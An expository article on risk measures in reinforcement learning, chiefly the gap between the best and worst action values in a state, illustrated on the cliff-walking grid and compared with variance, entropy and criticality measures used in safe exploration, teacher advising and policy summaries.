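# Intrinsic Risk Measures in Reinforcement Learning and Their Use in Safe Exploration

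## Reward, action values, exploration and three kinds of risk

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Some trials do damage. For example, a robot learning to walk can break a joint, and a trading program can lose money long before it trades well. Research on safe exploration looks for ways to limit such harm during learning. Much of it relies on numbers that the agent can compute from its own experience, such as how much an action's results vary, or how much better the best action in a situation is than the worst. Some writers call the risk these numbers measure "intrinsic", but they disagree on what the word covers.

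### A grid beside a cliff

A standard teaching example is a grid of four rows and twelve columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the goal in the bottom right corner. The ten squares between them are a cliff. Each square is a state, and the actions in every state are up, down, left and right. Each move brings a reward of −1, except that a move into the cliff brings −100 and returns the agent to the start. The attempt, or episode, ends when the agent reaches the goal.

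The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. On the cliff grid γ is 1, so every reward counts in full. The shortest path, along the edge, takes 13 moves and has a return of −13. A detour through the top row takes 17 moves and has a return of −17.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. For example, suppose the agent starts in the leftmost square above the cliff and follows the shortest path after its first move. Moving right is then worth −11, while moving down is worth −113 because the agent loses 100 and then needs 13 more moves from the start.

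At first the agent has none of these numbers. It keeps a table of estimates, often all zero to begin with, and corrects one entry after each move. Suppose it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′. The method known as Q-learning computes

δ = r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

and adds a fraction of δ to the entry Q(s,a). The quantity δ is the temporal-difference (TD) error: the reward plus the value of the next state, minus the value that the agent had predicted. A positive δ means that the move turned out better than predicted. Sarsa, a closely related method, has almost the same formula, but in place of the maximum it puts Q(s′,a′) for the action a′ that the agent really takes next.

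This small difference sends the two agents along different paths. Suppose each makes a random move one time in ten. A random move goes down one time in four, so each step beside the cliff carries a 1 in 40 chance of a fall. A walk along the edge crosses eleven exposed squares, including the start, where the dangerous direction is right, so the agent falls on roughly a quarter of its crossings. It loses well over 20 points per episode on average from these falls, while the detour loses four. Sarsa estimates the value of what the agent actually does, including its random moves, so its estimates account for the falls and the agent learns to go round by the upper rows. Q-learning estimates the value of the best policy regardless of how the agent behaves in the meantime, so its agent learns the better policy, along the edge, but collects less reward while learning because it occasionally falls.

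But Sarsa contains no measure of danger. Its caution comes from averaging over the agent's own random moves, and if those moves are gradually reduced to zero, both agents end up on the edge.

### Why ordinary exploration ignores danger

The random moves are there for a reason. An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate could stay stuck in a poor habit, because it would never find out where the other actions lead. Trying actions of uncertain value is exploration, and the rule in the cliff example is the simplest way to do it. Under ε-greedy choice the agent takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε it picks any action at random. The other common rule is Boltzmann or softmax choice, which *A Course in Dynamic Optimization* (2024) writes as

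Pr(a | s) = exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / Σ over a′ of exp(Q(s,a′)/τ).

The parameter τ is the temperature. A high temperature makes all actions nearly equally likely, and a low one makes the choice nearly greedy.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning* points out that an ε-greedy agent, when exploring, tries hopeless actions as often as promising ones. With ε at 0.1, the agent on the edge steps off with probability 0.025, however many times it has already fallen. With Boltzmann choice, correct action values and a temperature of 10, the agent steps down from the leftmost edge square only about once in 70,000 choices.

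But that protection depends on correct estimates, which the agent lacks early in learning. If all entries start at zero, each harmless move lowers its own entry below zero, and soon the only untried move, the step off the edge, has the highest estimate on the square. Boltzmann and greedy agents then both favour it. Expected values also don't show how widely outcomes vary. An action that returns −13 for certain has the same expected return as one that returns −11 in 98 cases out of 100 and −111 in the other two, so Boltzmann choice picks them equally often.

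García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe most exploration methods as "blind to the risk of actions". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) makes the same criticism of ε-greedy choice and of R-max, which treats unexplored actions optimistically and so seeks them out. It adds that more sophisticated strategies, which follow one exploratory plan over many steps, may do more harm than random moves, because a bad plan carried through can take the agent further into danger than a single bad step. Engineers often avoid the problem by hard-coding safeguards, such as making a robot helicopter override its policy and climb whenever it comes too close to the ground. This works where the designers can list the possible accidents in advance, which they probably cannot do for a system that runs a power grid. They also cannot always let the agent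 learn from its accidents because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes, a real drone cannot crash thousands of times.

### Chance, choice and ignorance

An agent may go over a cliff because of bad luck, a bad decision, or never having met a cliff before. In *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023) define these three kinds of risk. They reviewed 72 papers on safe reinforcement learning from 2017 to 2022 and found no general definition of risk in the field. Their definitions are based on the transition (s, a, s′), which consists of a state, an action, and the resulting state. Each transition has a utility U, the reward plus the value of the resulting state. The designer decides how to value states, for example by the expected return under the best policy.

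**Domain risk** is possible loss from chance. A set of transitions is a domain risk if, for every (s, a, s′) in it, the same action in the same state could have led to some other state s″, outside the set, with a higher utility:

U(s,a,s′) < U(s,a,s″).

The cliff grid as described so far has no domain risk, because each move has only one result. Ice along the edge would create some, because moving right from the same square would usually carry the agent onward but sometimes make it slide down and fall.

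**Policy risk** is possible loss from choice. A policy carries it if one of the transitions it can produce is worse than a transition that a different action b, taken in the same state, could have produced:

U(s,a,s′) < U(s,b,s″).

A simple example of policy risk is an agent that has mapped the whole grid but whose policy still moves down at the edge. Policy risk need not involve danger, however. The 17-move detour on a dry grid also qualifies, because it gives up four points for no benefit. Even the best policy on an icy grid can carry policy risk, because the definition compares single transitions rather than averages, and a reckless move would occasionally have turned out well. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues accept that any non-trivial problem contains policy risk, and they exclude it when they count risk factors, their term for the dangerous features of an environment.

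**Exploration risk** is possible loss from ignorance. The agent has a confidence K(s,a), which is 0 for an action it knows nothing about and approaches 1 as its picture of the action improves. For a confidence threshold k and a utility threshold u, a set of transitions is an exploration risk if every one of them is both untried and undesirable:

K(s,a) < k and U(s,a,s′) < u.

An agent's first step off the cliff is an example of exploration risk. Another example, from Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, is a hole in a world without randomness. The hole is an exploration risk until the agent learns where it is, and it is never a domain risk. Of the three kinds of risk, only exploration risk decreases as the agent learns more.

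The three kinds of risk overlap. For an agent with no knowledge, a high enough u makes every domain risk and every policy risk an exploration risk too. Conversely, a fall during exploration need not be an exploration risk. A Q-learning agent that has gone over the edge fifty times has a good estimate of that step's value. It falls again because ε-greedy selection picks a move whose low value is already in its table. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues define a policy as one fixed action per state, so a randomised rule does not quite fit their formula, but the loss in effect comes from the agent's choice of action. More data will not remove this loss while ε stays fixed.

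Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) calls the first irreducible and the second reducible. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) illustrates the difference with a coin. After many flips, an observer can estimate the probability of heads closely, but the next flip is as uncertain as the first. Similarly, an agent that has crossed the ice a thousand times may have learned that it slips on one step in twenty, but it still cannot predict the next slip.

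How much uncertainty counts as irreducible, or aleatoric, depends on what the state records. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty in classifiers, notes that measuring additional features can reduce the aleatoric part. For example, an agent with a sensor for ice could predict some slips that would otherwise seem random. *Uncertainty-Driven Replay Memory for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that existing methods for estimating uncertainty often need several neural networks, or several passes through one, which adds computation.

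Domain risk requires aleatoric uncertainty, and exploration risk comes from epistemic uncertainty. Policy risk requires neither, since an agent can choose badly even in a fully known, deterministic world. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues counted 178 risk factors in the 72 papers they reviewed, of which 90 involved only epistemic uncertainty and 88 involved both kinds. None was purely aleatoric, because they define an agent as starting with no knowledge, which makes every risk partly epistemic. They conclude that safer exploration could mitigate roughly half of the risks an agent faces. That conclusion is generous, because the count is weak evidence about the mix of dangers a deployed agent would face. It covers test problems that researchers chose to build, many of them grid worlds and simulated robots, and 67 of the 178 factors had no real-world consequences.

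### Changing the objective or changing the exploration

García and Fernández sort safe reinforcement learning methods by where they introduce caution. One branch changes the optimisation criterion, so the agent no longer simply maximises expected return. They use "return" for the expected sum of rewards, where most authors mean the sum itself. A worst-case criterion ranks policies by their lowest return. A risk-sensitive criterion trades expected return against a penalty, such as one for variance or for the probability of ending in an error state. A constrained criterion selects the policy with the highest expected return among those that respect some limit, and a few other criteria come from finance. If there is ice along the edge of the cliff, an agent with a worst-case objective keeps to the row above the ice and still does so after learning ends, however rare slips are.

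The other branch keeps expected return as the goal and changes only how the agent chooses exploratory actions. Outside knowledge can guide this choice through initial estimates, demonstrations, or a teacher who steps in. A risk measure can also guide it by making dangerous actions less likely, which García and Fernández call risk-directed exploration. A teacher might keep the agent away from the icy edge for its first hundred episodes, but the agent could still end up walking there if the edge has the highest expected return.

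A cautious objective usually does not make the learning process cautious. García and Fernández found that most methods with a changed objective aim for a safe final policy, and that many of them explore with greedy or ε-greedy action selection during learning. One such method penalises the probability of reaching an error state, but its agent has to reach error states repeatedly before it can estimate that probability. A changed objective also distorts the action values, so they no longer reflect what the actions are really worth in the long run. Risk-directed exploration keeps the original values, but it also offers little protection in the early steps, because the agent must first learn the risk measure from experience. García and Fernández conclude that in high-risk environments an agent cannot avoid undesirable situations completely without some external knowledge.

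Changing the objective and changing exploration are not sharply separate branches, as they acknowledge, because a new objective changes which actions look good and therefore how the agent explores. The same quantity can also be used in either branch. One risk-directed exploration method computes an action's "controllability" from the size of its TD errors and adds it as a bonus when the agent chooses an action. If controllability were instead a constraint on the policy, the method would belong to the changed objectives, and the algorithm would behave differently. In the later papers that Villalobos-Arias and colleagues reviewed, changed objectives were more common than changed exploration. Constrained criteria were the most common, with 18 papers, and no paper used a worst-case criterion.

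### What "intrinsic" refers to

The word "intrinsic" has different meanings across these distinctions. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues describe domain risk as an intrinsic loss of expected utility. *Information-Directed Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) equates intrinsic with aleatoric uncertainty, and includes randomness in the agent's own policy. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2019) attributes intrinsic uncertainty to the environment alone. An ε-greedy agent on the dry cliff grid therefore faces intrinsic uncertainty under the 2018 definition but not under the 2019 one.

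An intrinsic reward is a separate concept, a bonus that attracts the agent to unfamiliar states. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that some of these bonuses mix the two kinds of uncertainty, so they may not shrink as the agent gains experience in a noisy environment. For example, a bonus for surprise could keep drawing the agent back to the icy edge after it had learned all it could about the ice.

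The meaning of "risk" also varies between papers. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* uses it as a synonym for aleatoric uncertainty, which excludes uncertainty from lack of knowledge. García and Fernández list variance, TD errors, error states, unknown states and the judgment of a human observer among the things researchers have measured as risk, and they stress that different choices lead to different "safe" policies.

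These measures are easier to tell apart by their formulas than by their names. The best-to-worst gap is the highest action value minus the lowest. On the leftmost square above the dry cliff, it is 102, although nothing there is random. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. If the agent moves right from that same square and then follows the shortest path, CVaR is −11, because only one outcome is possible. If ice covered the whole grid, so that the agent slid one square in a random direction whichever action it took, CVaR would be very low because falls would be common, but the gap would be zero because the choice of action would change nothing.

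## The gap between the best and the worst action in a state

The best-to-worst gap reduces the action values of a state to one number:

I(s) = max over a of Q(s,a) − min over a of Q(s,a).

On the leftmost square above the dry cliff, the gap is 102 because moving down is worth −113, while moving right is worth −11 and moving up or left −13. One square higher, moving right or down is worth −12 and moving up or left −14, so the gap is 2. Along the edge, the gap grows by one with each square to the right, reaching 111 above the last square of the cliff, because a fall from farther along loses more progress.

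The gap is the most expected return that one wrong choice can lose if all later choices follow the policy that Q evaluates. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, call it state importance. They observe that in some game states any move will do, while in others a single move can win or lose the game. They took the formula from Clouse, who had used it to estimate how confident a learner was in a state. Torrey and Taylor instead computed it from the final action values of a trained agent that advised a beginner. This matters because a small gap in a beginner's own action values may only mean that it has not yet learned how its actions differ.

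Spielberg and Azaria (2018), in *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning*, use "criticality" for the broader idea of how strongly the choice of action in a state influences the outcome. A human trainer can rate states for criticality without knowing any action values, though Spielberg and Azaria concede that good ratings for every state may be hard to get. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) describes their definition as making criticality proportional to the variance of the optimal action values. The gap between the best and the worst action is another way to measure criticality.

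The gap between the best and the worst action is easy to confuse with the "action gap", which is the best action value minus the second best. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas, 2017) calls the best-to-worst difference a "value gap", which makes the names even more similar. On the leftmost edge square the action gap is 2, the difference between −11 and −13. The action gap determines how accurate the estimates have to be: if each is off by less than half the gap, the best action still ranks first. An agent whose estimates are off by 5 may well rank up above right on that square, but it loses only two points by doing so.

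### What one random move can cost

Suppose that the agent's usual policy takes the action with the highest value, and that Q is exact for that policy. In state s the agent makes one ε-greedy choice and then returns to its usual policy. With probability 1 − ε it loses nothing. With probability ε it picks an action a at random and loses max Q − Q(s,a), which is at most I(s). Therefore

expected loss = ε × (max Q − average Q) ≤ ε × I(s).

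A designer who accepts an expected loss of c per decision can set ε to c / I(s) in each state, or to 1 where that ratio is greater than 1. With c = 0.5, the agent may choose at random one time in four in the square above the edge, but only one time in 204 on the edge.

The bound is loose on this edge square, where three of the four actions lose two points or less and the true expected loss is ε × 26.5. In general, if the agent picks uniformly among |A| actions, the average loss lies between I(s)/|A| and (1 − 1/|A|) × I(s), because the worst action loses the whole gap and the best one loses nothing. The edge square's average of 26.5 is near the lower limit. But the looser bound holds however the agent picks its exploratory action, even if it picks the worst one every time.

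An agent that explores at every step adds up these losses. Write V(s) for the value of state s under the usual policy. The expected shortfall over an episode is then

E[ Σ over t of γᵗ × (V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ,aₜ)) ],

where the states and actions are those of the exploring agent. The identity holds because Q(sₜ,aₜ) equals the expected reward plus γ times the value of the next state, so the intermediate values cancel in the sum. A budget of c per decision therefore limits the expected shortfall to c times the expected number of steps, or to c / (1 − γ) if γ is below 1.

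The analysis above concerns averages. When one choice in 204 is random, the agent on the leftmost edge square still steps off about once in 816 visits and loses the full 102 each time. A smaller budget makes falls less frequent but does not reduce the loss from each one.

Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, tested a cruder rule of this kind, with only two levels of exploration. They measured a state's importance by the variance of its action values, weighting all actions equally. In the tenth of states with the highest variance, their agent took the greedy action with probability 0.95. In one test, a maze of 121 squares had a column of cliffs down the middle with a single safe square, where the variance was highest. Their agent needed a median of 6,450 steps to learn the shortest path, compared with 22,815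 for an ordinary ε-greedy agent that explored about equally often overall. Caution in the critical states therefore sped up learning in this maze, but how many falls it prevented is unclear because they compared the agents on learning speed.

### Averages, variance and entropy

Other measures use more than the highest and lowest action values. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) subtract the average value from the best in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*. Taylor, Carboni and colleagues (2014) propose the variance and the mean absolute deviation (the average distance from the mean) in *Reinforcement Learning Agents Providing Advice in Complex Video Games*. They object that the best-to-worst gap is a biased estimate of spread and discards information, because it can be the same whether the values are evenly distributed or all but one lie close to the maximum.

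Three states with 21 actions each show how much the measures disagree. Grushin and colleagues use the first and third to argue against variance.

| Measure | One action worth 100, twenty worth −100 | One action worth −100, twenty worth 100 | Actions worth −100, −90, …, 90, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-to-worst gap | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Best minus average | 190 | 9.5 | 100 |
| Variance | 1,814 | 1,814 | 3,667 |
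| Standard deviation | 43 | 43 | 61 |
| Mean absolute deviation | 18 | 18 | 52 |
| Policy entropy (Boltzmann choice, τ = 50) | 1.38 | 3.00 | 2.53 |
| Action gap | 200 | 0 | 10 |

Variance is twice as high when the action values are evenly spaced as when one action is good and twenty are bad, although a random move loses only about half as much in the evenly spaced case. This is because variance measures distance from the average, and when twenty of the 21 actions are bad, the average is itself close to −100. Variance is also the same for one good action among bad ones as for one bad action among good ones. The mean absolute deviation has the same two faults.

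The value of the best action minus the average over all actions is the expected loss from a uniformly random move. Grushin and colleagues define true criticality as the expected drop in return when random actions replace the agent's own for n steps in a row. The two measures are equal when n is 1 and the policy already picks the best action. For ε-greedy exploration, best minus average is a better guide than the gap between best and worst. But it is only 9.5 in a state where one of 21 actions is 200 worse than the rest, and the agent may choose that action deliberately because it has never tried it and overestimates its value. The possible loss is then 200, which only the gap shows.

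These quantities also depend on how the average weights the actions. *Critical-State RL* (2026), on training agents that use tools over several turns, treats two of them as separate conditions. The first is "headroom", the best value minus the average under a starting policy. The second is that the action values vary under the current policy. An agent that always takes the same mediocre action has headroom but no variance, and it can't learn from the better action because it never tries it.

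Policy entropy needs no action values at all. It is

H(s) = −Σ over a of π(a|s) log π(a|s),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a. It is 0 if the policy always takes the same action, and with 21 actions it reaches its maximum of 3.04 if all are equally likely. Huang and colleagues call a state critical if the entropy is low, on the grounds that the policy strongly prefers a few actions there. The table shows a weakness of this test. With one disastrous action among twenty good ones, the entropy is nearly at its maximum, because the policy spreads its choices over the good actions and merely avoids the bad one. Huang and colleagues also warn that ordinary training can produce a nearly deterministic policy, for which every state looks critical. They therefore trained their agents with a bonus for acting randomly, and even then they found the test based on action values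 more reliable.

In *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interpret entropy the opposite way, using high entropy as a sign of criticality. They based this on a study of language-model agents that answer questions by searching the web. At each of 294 states, they resampled the agent's action, let the agent continue without further randomness, and measured the standard deviation of the final reward. In more than half of the states, the choice of action had almost no effect on the reward, while in about a tenth the standard deviation was above 0.4. Entropy was higher in the states where the choice had a large effect.

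The two readings differ because Shen and colleagues draw the alternative actions from the agent's own policy. If the agent always does the same thing in a state, their criticality is zero, even if every other action would be ruinous. That suits their purpose of finding the decisions from which the agent can learn most. It would be a poor basis for safe exploration, because a cliff that the agent reliably avoids would count as harmless even though a random move could carry the agent over it. The choice of sign also causes mistakes. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) say that they look for important states by maximising negative entropy, but they print the formula for entropy, and maximising that would select the opposite states.

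### Why the gap misses chance

Suppose state A has two actions, one that always returns 10 and one that always returns −100. The gap is 110, and there is no randomness. State B also has two actions, but each returns 100 or −100 with equal probability. Both have an expected return of 0, so the gap is 0, although the possible outcomes differ by 200.

Karino and colleagues' derivation of their measure shows what is missing. If an agent picks its action at random, the variance of its return splits into two parts:

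Var(return) = Var over a of Q(s,a) + average over a of Var(return | a).

The first part of the variance comes from the choice of action, and the second comes from chance after that choice. Karino and colleagues keep only the first part. When both actions are equally likely, the total variance is 3,025 in state A, all from the choice of action, and 10,000 in state B, all from chance.

The rule ε ≤ c / I(s) therefore allows completely random behaviour in state B. This is correct for expected loss, since no choice in B is better than any other. But the agent loses 100 on half of its visits, and it can prevent that only by staying out of B. The values of earlier actions give it no reason to avoid B, because a state that returns 0 on average has the same value as one that always returns 0.

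The gap can also be zero when the choice of action matters. In the earlier example, the certain −13 and the gamble have the same average return, so the gap is zero, but an agent that wants to avoid −111 would clearly choose the certain −13. The gap therefore measures policy risk in terms of averages and does not indicate domain risk.

### What the gap takes for granted

Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the gap by ten and the variance by a hundred, so a threshold chosen for one task is of little use in another. Taylor and colleagues add that thresholds are harder to tune for a squared quantity such as the variance. Grushin and colleagues see an advantage in measuring the gap in reward units, because the person supervising the agent can interpret an expected loss of two points more easily than a difference between two action probabilities.

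But the gap doesn't distinguish a missed prize from an injury, since actions worth 100 and 0 have the same gap as actions worth 0 and −100. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu, 2022) gives an example from a small version of Pac-Man, in which one policy aimed to eat all the ordinary food and eating a pill brought a penalty. Positions right beside the pill had a large gap, because eating it or moving away made a large difference to the return. The formula therefore rated them as important, though Luss and colleagues point out that nobody would want to guide Pac-Man towards them. The gap also doesn't reflect any harm that the reward function leaves out.

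An action's Q-value is the return expected if the agent follows a particular policy afterwards. Fachantidis and colleagues point out that this condition fails when a teacher gives occasional advice, because the student soon goes back to its own policy. A far-sighted teacher may recommend a move in Pac-Man that helps only if the player also follows the rest of the teacher's plan.

The opposite problem arises if Q belongs to a bad policy. If the agent will steer badly later and crash whatever it does now, all the action values are equally low and the gap is close to zero. Grushin and colleagues acknowledge the same flaw in true criticality, which can be low just before an agent destroys itself. Using the optimal policy instead would remove the flaw, but they rejected this as impractical because someone would first have to find that policy.

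The gap correctly measures the harm of a mistake only if the agent acts well afterwards. In the square above the edge, the gap is 2, and moving down doesn't reduce the return because a shortest path can run along either row. But the move brings the agent to the edge, where a second random move can reduce the return by more than 100. Grushin and colleagues found a similar effect in Beamrider, an Atari shooting game, where a single random action usually did little harm but sixteen in a row were usually enough to affect the agent's performance.

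An agent has to estimate its action values, and it has the least data on the actions it avoids. Suppose the value table for the cliff grid starts at zero and each update moves an entry a tenth of the way to its target. Before the first fall, the untried step off the edge looks best, as explained earlier, and the estimated gap is tiny. The first fall lowers that step's entry to about −10. As the entry for moving right drops towards its true value of −11, stepping off looks best again, and a second fall lowers its entry to about −20. A greedy agent then stops stepping off, with an estimated gap of about 9 when the true gap is 102. The rule c / I(s) would allow this agent about eleven times as much exploration as it would with the true gap, and only further falls would correct the estimate.

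Random errors have the opposite effect and make the estimated gap too large. If 21 actions are equally good but each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10, the estimated gap averages about 38, because the formula subtracts the lowest estimate from the highest. In *Criticality-Based Advice in Reinforcement Learning (Student Abstract)*, Spielberg and Azaria make the related criticism that agents that use their own action values to decide when to ask for advice work poorly while those values are inaccurate. Grushin and colleagues add that the action an agent ranks worst may not be bad, so replacing the best action with it can understate how much the choice of action matters.

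Even with perfect estimates, the worst action may be one that no sensible agent would take. Spielberg and Azaria give the example of a car on a straight, empty road. The state seems harmless, but it is critical by definition because a sudden turn of the wheel would send the car into a wall. They suggest giving more weight to plausible actions.

Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, restrict the comparison to small errors. They work on robots that imitate an expert, and they define the criticality of a state as the worst loss that a small change to the expert's action a* can cause. With higher values better, this is

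C(s) = Q(s,a*) − min over a close to a* of Q(s,a).

To estimate the gap between the best and the worst action in a state, Ciftci and colleagues train an adversary that disturbs the robot's actions, within fixed limits, to make the task fail. The adversary stays active at later steps, so the measure does not assume that the robot can recover undisturbed. In a simulated task in which a robot picks up a hammer, the score rose just before the grasp, when a slight misalignment would make the robot drop the hammer. The variance of the action values and the gap between the best and the average value both peaked during contact instead of at that moment. Ciftci and colleagues explain that those measures require accurate values for every action, while theirs requires them only near the actions the robot takes. This evidence comes from a single demonstration. The method also requires an expert's actions,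 which an agent learning from scratch does not have, and many deliberately disturbed trials, which outside a simulator could cause the damage that safe exploration tries to avoid.

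## How the gap is used, and how well it predicts harm

The best-to-worst gap was first used to decide when a learner should get help. In Clouse's 1996 thesis on apprentice learning, a learner asked a teacher for advice wherever the gap in its own action values was small, which Clouse took as a sign of low confidence. In Torrey and Taylor's scheme, the teacher instead decides when to give advice, and gives it where its own gap is large.

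### Advice on a budget

The teacher is a trained agent that observes a beginner and can suggest an action at most n times. The limit stands for a human student's patience or the cost of communication. Under Torrey and Taylor's rule, importance advising, the teacher checks two conditions in each state that the student reaches:

n > 0 and I(s) ≥ t.

If both conditions hold, the teacher suggests the action its own policy would take, and n drops by one. With the threshold t at zero, the teacher uses up its budget in the first n states. Torrey and Taylor call this early advising and use it as their baseline. In a variant called mistake correcting, the student announces its next action, and the teacher steps in only if it would have chosen a different action.

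They tested these rules in two games. In Pac-Man, the player collects pellets in a maze until a ghost catches it. Random play earns about 250 points, while trained agents average 2,600 with 16 simple features describing the maze and 3,800 with seven carefully engineered ones. The teacher could give 1,000 hints, about half the number of moves in one good game, while students without a teacher needed 400 to 800 games to learn. In Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and the teacher could give 100 hints.

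Students usually learned a little faster with importance advising than with early advising, although the difference was not significant for every pairing of teacher and student. Mistake correcting generally did better than both. These results somewhat overstate how well the gap works, because Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each teacher and reported the best one for each pairing. In Pac-Man the best thresholds ranged from 20 to 250. Taylor and colleagues found that their Pac-Man student learned well with a threshold of 100, but with 250 it learned hardly faster than a student without a teacher. They found no significant difference when they replaced the gap with the variance or the mean absolute deviation, even though these measures can rank states very differently.

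Taylor and colleagues also tried a small battle from the strategy game StarCraft, with 50 hints. Importance advising beat learning alone but was not significantly better than early advising. One of their results shows why learning speed is a poor proxy for safety. The agent lost 0.3 points per step, so it lost 300 points if it wandered for the full 1,000 steps, but only about 15 if it walked straight to the enemy and died. Students of a poorly trained teacher learned to die quickly. A gap computed from these rewards would rank a quick death far above wandering.

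### Assuming that the student will do its worst

Fachantidis and colleagues explain why a large gap is a reasonable trigger for advice. A hint is worth the difference it makes,

Q(s,a*) − Q(s,â),

where a* is the action the teacher suggests and â is the action the student would otherwise have taken. The teacher usually doesn't know â. Importance advising in effect assumes that the student will take the worst action available, which turns the difference into I(s). Fachantidis and colleagues call this assumption pessimistic and say that it represents the risk of the state.

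The assumption can be far from the truth. Suppose a student on the leftmost edge square of the cliff grid is about to move up. A hint to move right would save it two points, but measured by the gap, the hint is worth 102.

Their algorithm, Q-Teaching, uses the same difference as a reward to teach the teacher when to give advice. The teacher keeps a second set of action values for two actions, advising and staying silent. Its state includes the remaining budget and a measure of the student's progress, such as the number of games played. The reward is Q(s,a*) − Q(s,â) for advising and zero for staying silent. The teaching session ends when the budget runs out, so advice given where the difference is small can't be saved for a state where it is larger. One version always takes â to be the worst action, and the other uses the action that the student announces. Neither version needs a hand-tuned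 threshold.

Fachantidis and colleagues compared the methods in Pac-Man, using the same trained agent as the advisor each time. The table gives the student's average score over 1,000 training games.

| Teaching method | Student announces its next move? | 16-feature student | 7-feature student |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 1,485 | 3,080 |
| Early advising | No | 1,910 | 3,113 |
| Importance advising | No | 2,027 | 3,162 |
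| Q-Teaching, worst action assumed | No | 2,048 | 3,116 |
| Mistake correcting | Yes | 2,086 | 3,430 |
| Q-Teaching, worst action assumed | Yes | 2,103 | 3,235 |
| Q-Teaching, announced action | Yes | 2,062 | 3,222 |

For the 16-feature student, early advising alone added 425 points, and using the gap to choose when to advise added another 117. For the 7-feature student, no method was significantly better than no advice unless the student announced its moves, in which case mistake correcting added 350 points. The gap measures how bad a mistake would be but not how likely the student is to make one, and the likelihood mattered more for a fairly competent student.

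Oddly, Q-Teaching did slightly worse with the announced action than with the pessimistic assumption. Fachantidis and colleagues think this is because the student keeps changing as it learns, which makes the teacher's reward keep changing too and requires more training.

### Choosing which states to show people

A person who has to decide whether to trust an agent cannot watch it for thousands of steps, so Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, use the gap to select a short summary of its behaviour. According to *From Actions to Words* (2025), which uses these summaries as a baseline, the algorithm runs the agent in simulation and computes I(s) at each step. If the value is higher than the lowest in the summary so far, the algorithm replaces the lowest-scoring state with the new one and includes a few steps before and after the new state for context.

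Selecting the states with the largest gaps can fill the summary with near-copies of the same scene. For example, when an agent follows the shortest path on the cliff grid, the five states with the largest gaps are the last five squares along the edge, with gaps from 107 to 111, and the agent moves right in all of them. A second version of the algorithm therefore compares each new state only with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps whichever has the larger gap. This lets less important but different states stay in the summary. Amir and Amir found that the added variety helped people further.

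Huang and colleagues show people a list of the states that a robot's policy treats as critical. In their user studies, this helped people make better-informed decisions about the robot. Because the list reflects how the policy represents the task, a missing state can be as informative as a listed one. If a driving policy's list contains no pedestrian crossings, for example, a person who knows about driving has a reason to worry, but someone who doesn't know the task would not notice the omission.

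The main objection is that critical states may not represent the policy as a whole. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the result a "restricted view" of what the agent can do. A summary of emergencies would not show that an agent handles them well but wastes most of its time in between. Luss and colleagues instead choose states based on where the policy is heading. In a grid of four connected rooms, their method picks out the doorways, because many of the agent's likely paths run through them. They report that their explanations helped people understand the policy better. Doorways are probably more useful for predicting what an agent will usually do, but critical states such as cliff edges are better for finding out whether it will do something terrible, provided that the agent's action values identify those states correctly.

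### Criticality and the length of an update

Criticality can also determine how an agent learns from what has happened. Ordinary Q-learning corrects an entry after each move, so information about a distant reward moves back only one state at a time. An n-step update instead waits for n rewards and then adds the estimated value of the state it has reached:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿ max over a of Q(sₙ,a).

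The information spreads faster, but a bad exploratory move within those n steps counts against the first action, even if the first action was right. The varying step-number algorithm, which Spielberg and Azaria (2022), in *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, propose, chooses n separately for each update. Each state has a criticality between 0 and 1, and the update stops at the first state where

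crit(s₁) + … + crit(sₙ) ≥ 1.

Suppose the squares along the cliff edge have criticality 1 and all others 0. An agent that walks to the goal through the upper rows updates the value of each of those moves directly from the final result. An agent on the edge updates one square at a time, so a random fall lowers the value of the step that caused it but not the values of the correct steps before it.

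Spielberg and Azaria tested the algorithm in three environments. On a branching road where only the junctions offer a choice, the algorithm found the best route after about 1,000 episodes, compared with about 6,000 for Q-learning. In a shooting game where nothing the agent does matters after it fires its only bullet, the algorithm reached an average score of zero after about 100 episodes, compared with about 1,500 for Q-learning. Both tasks suit the method unusually well because the experimenters could specify exactly which states were critical.

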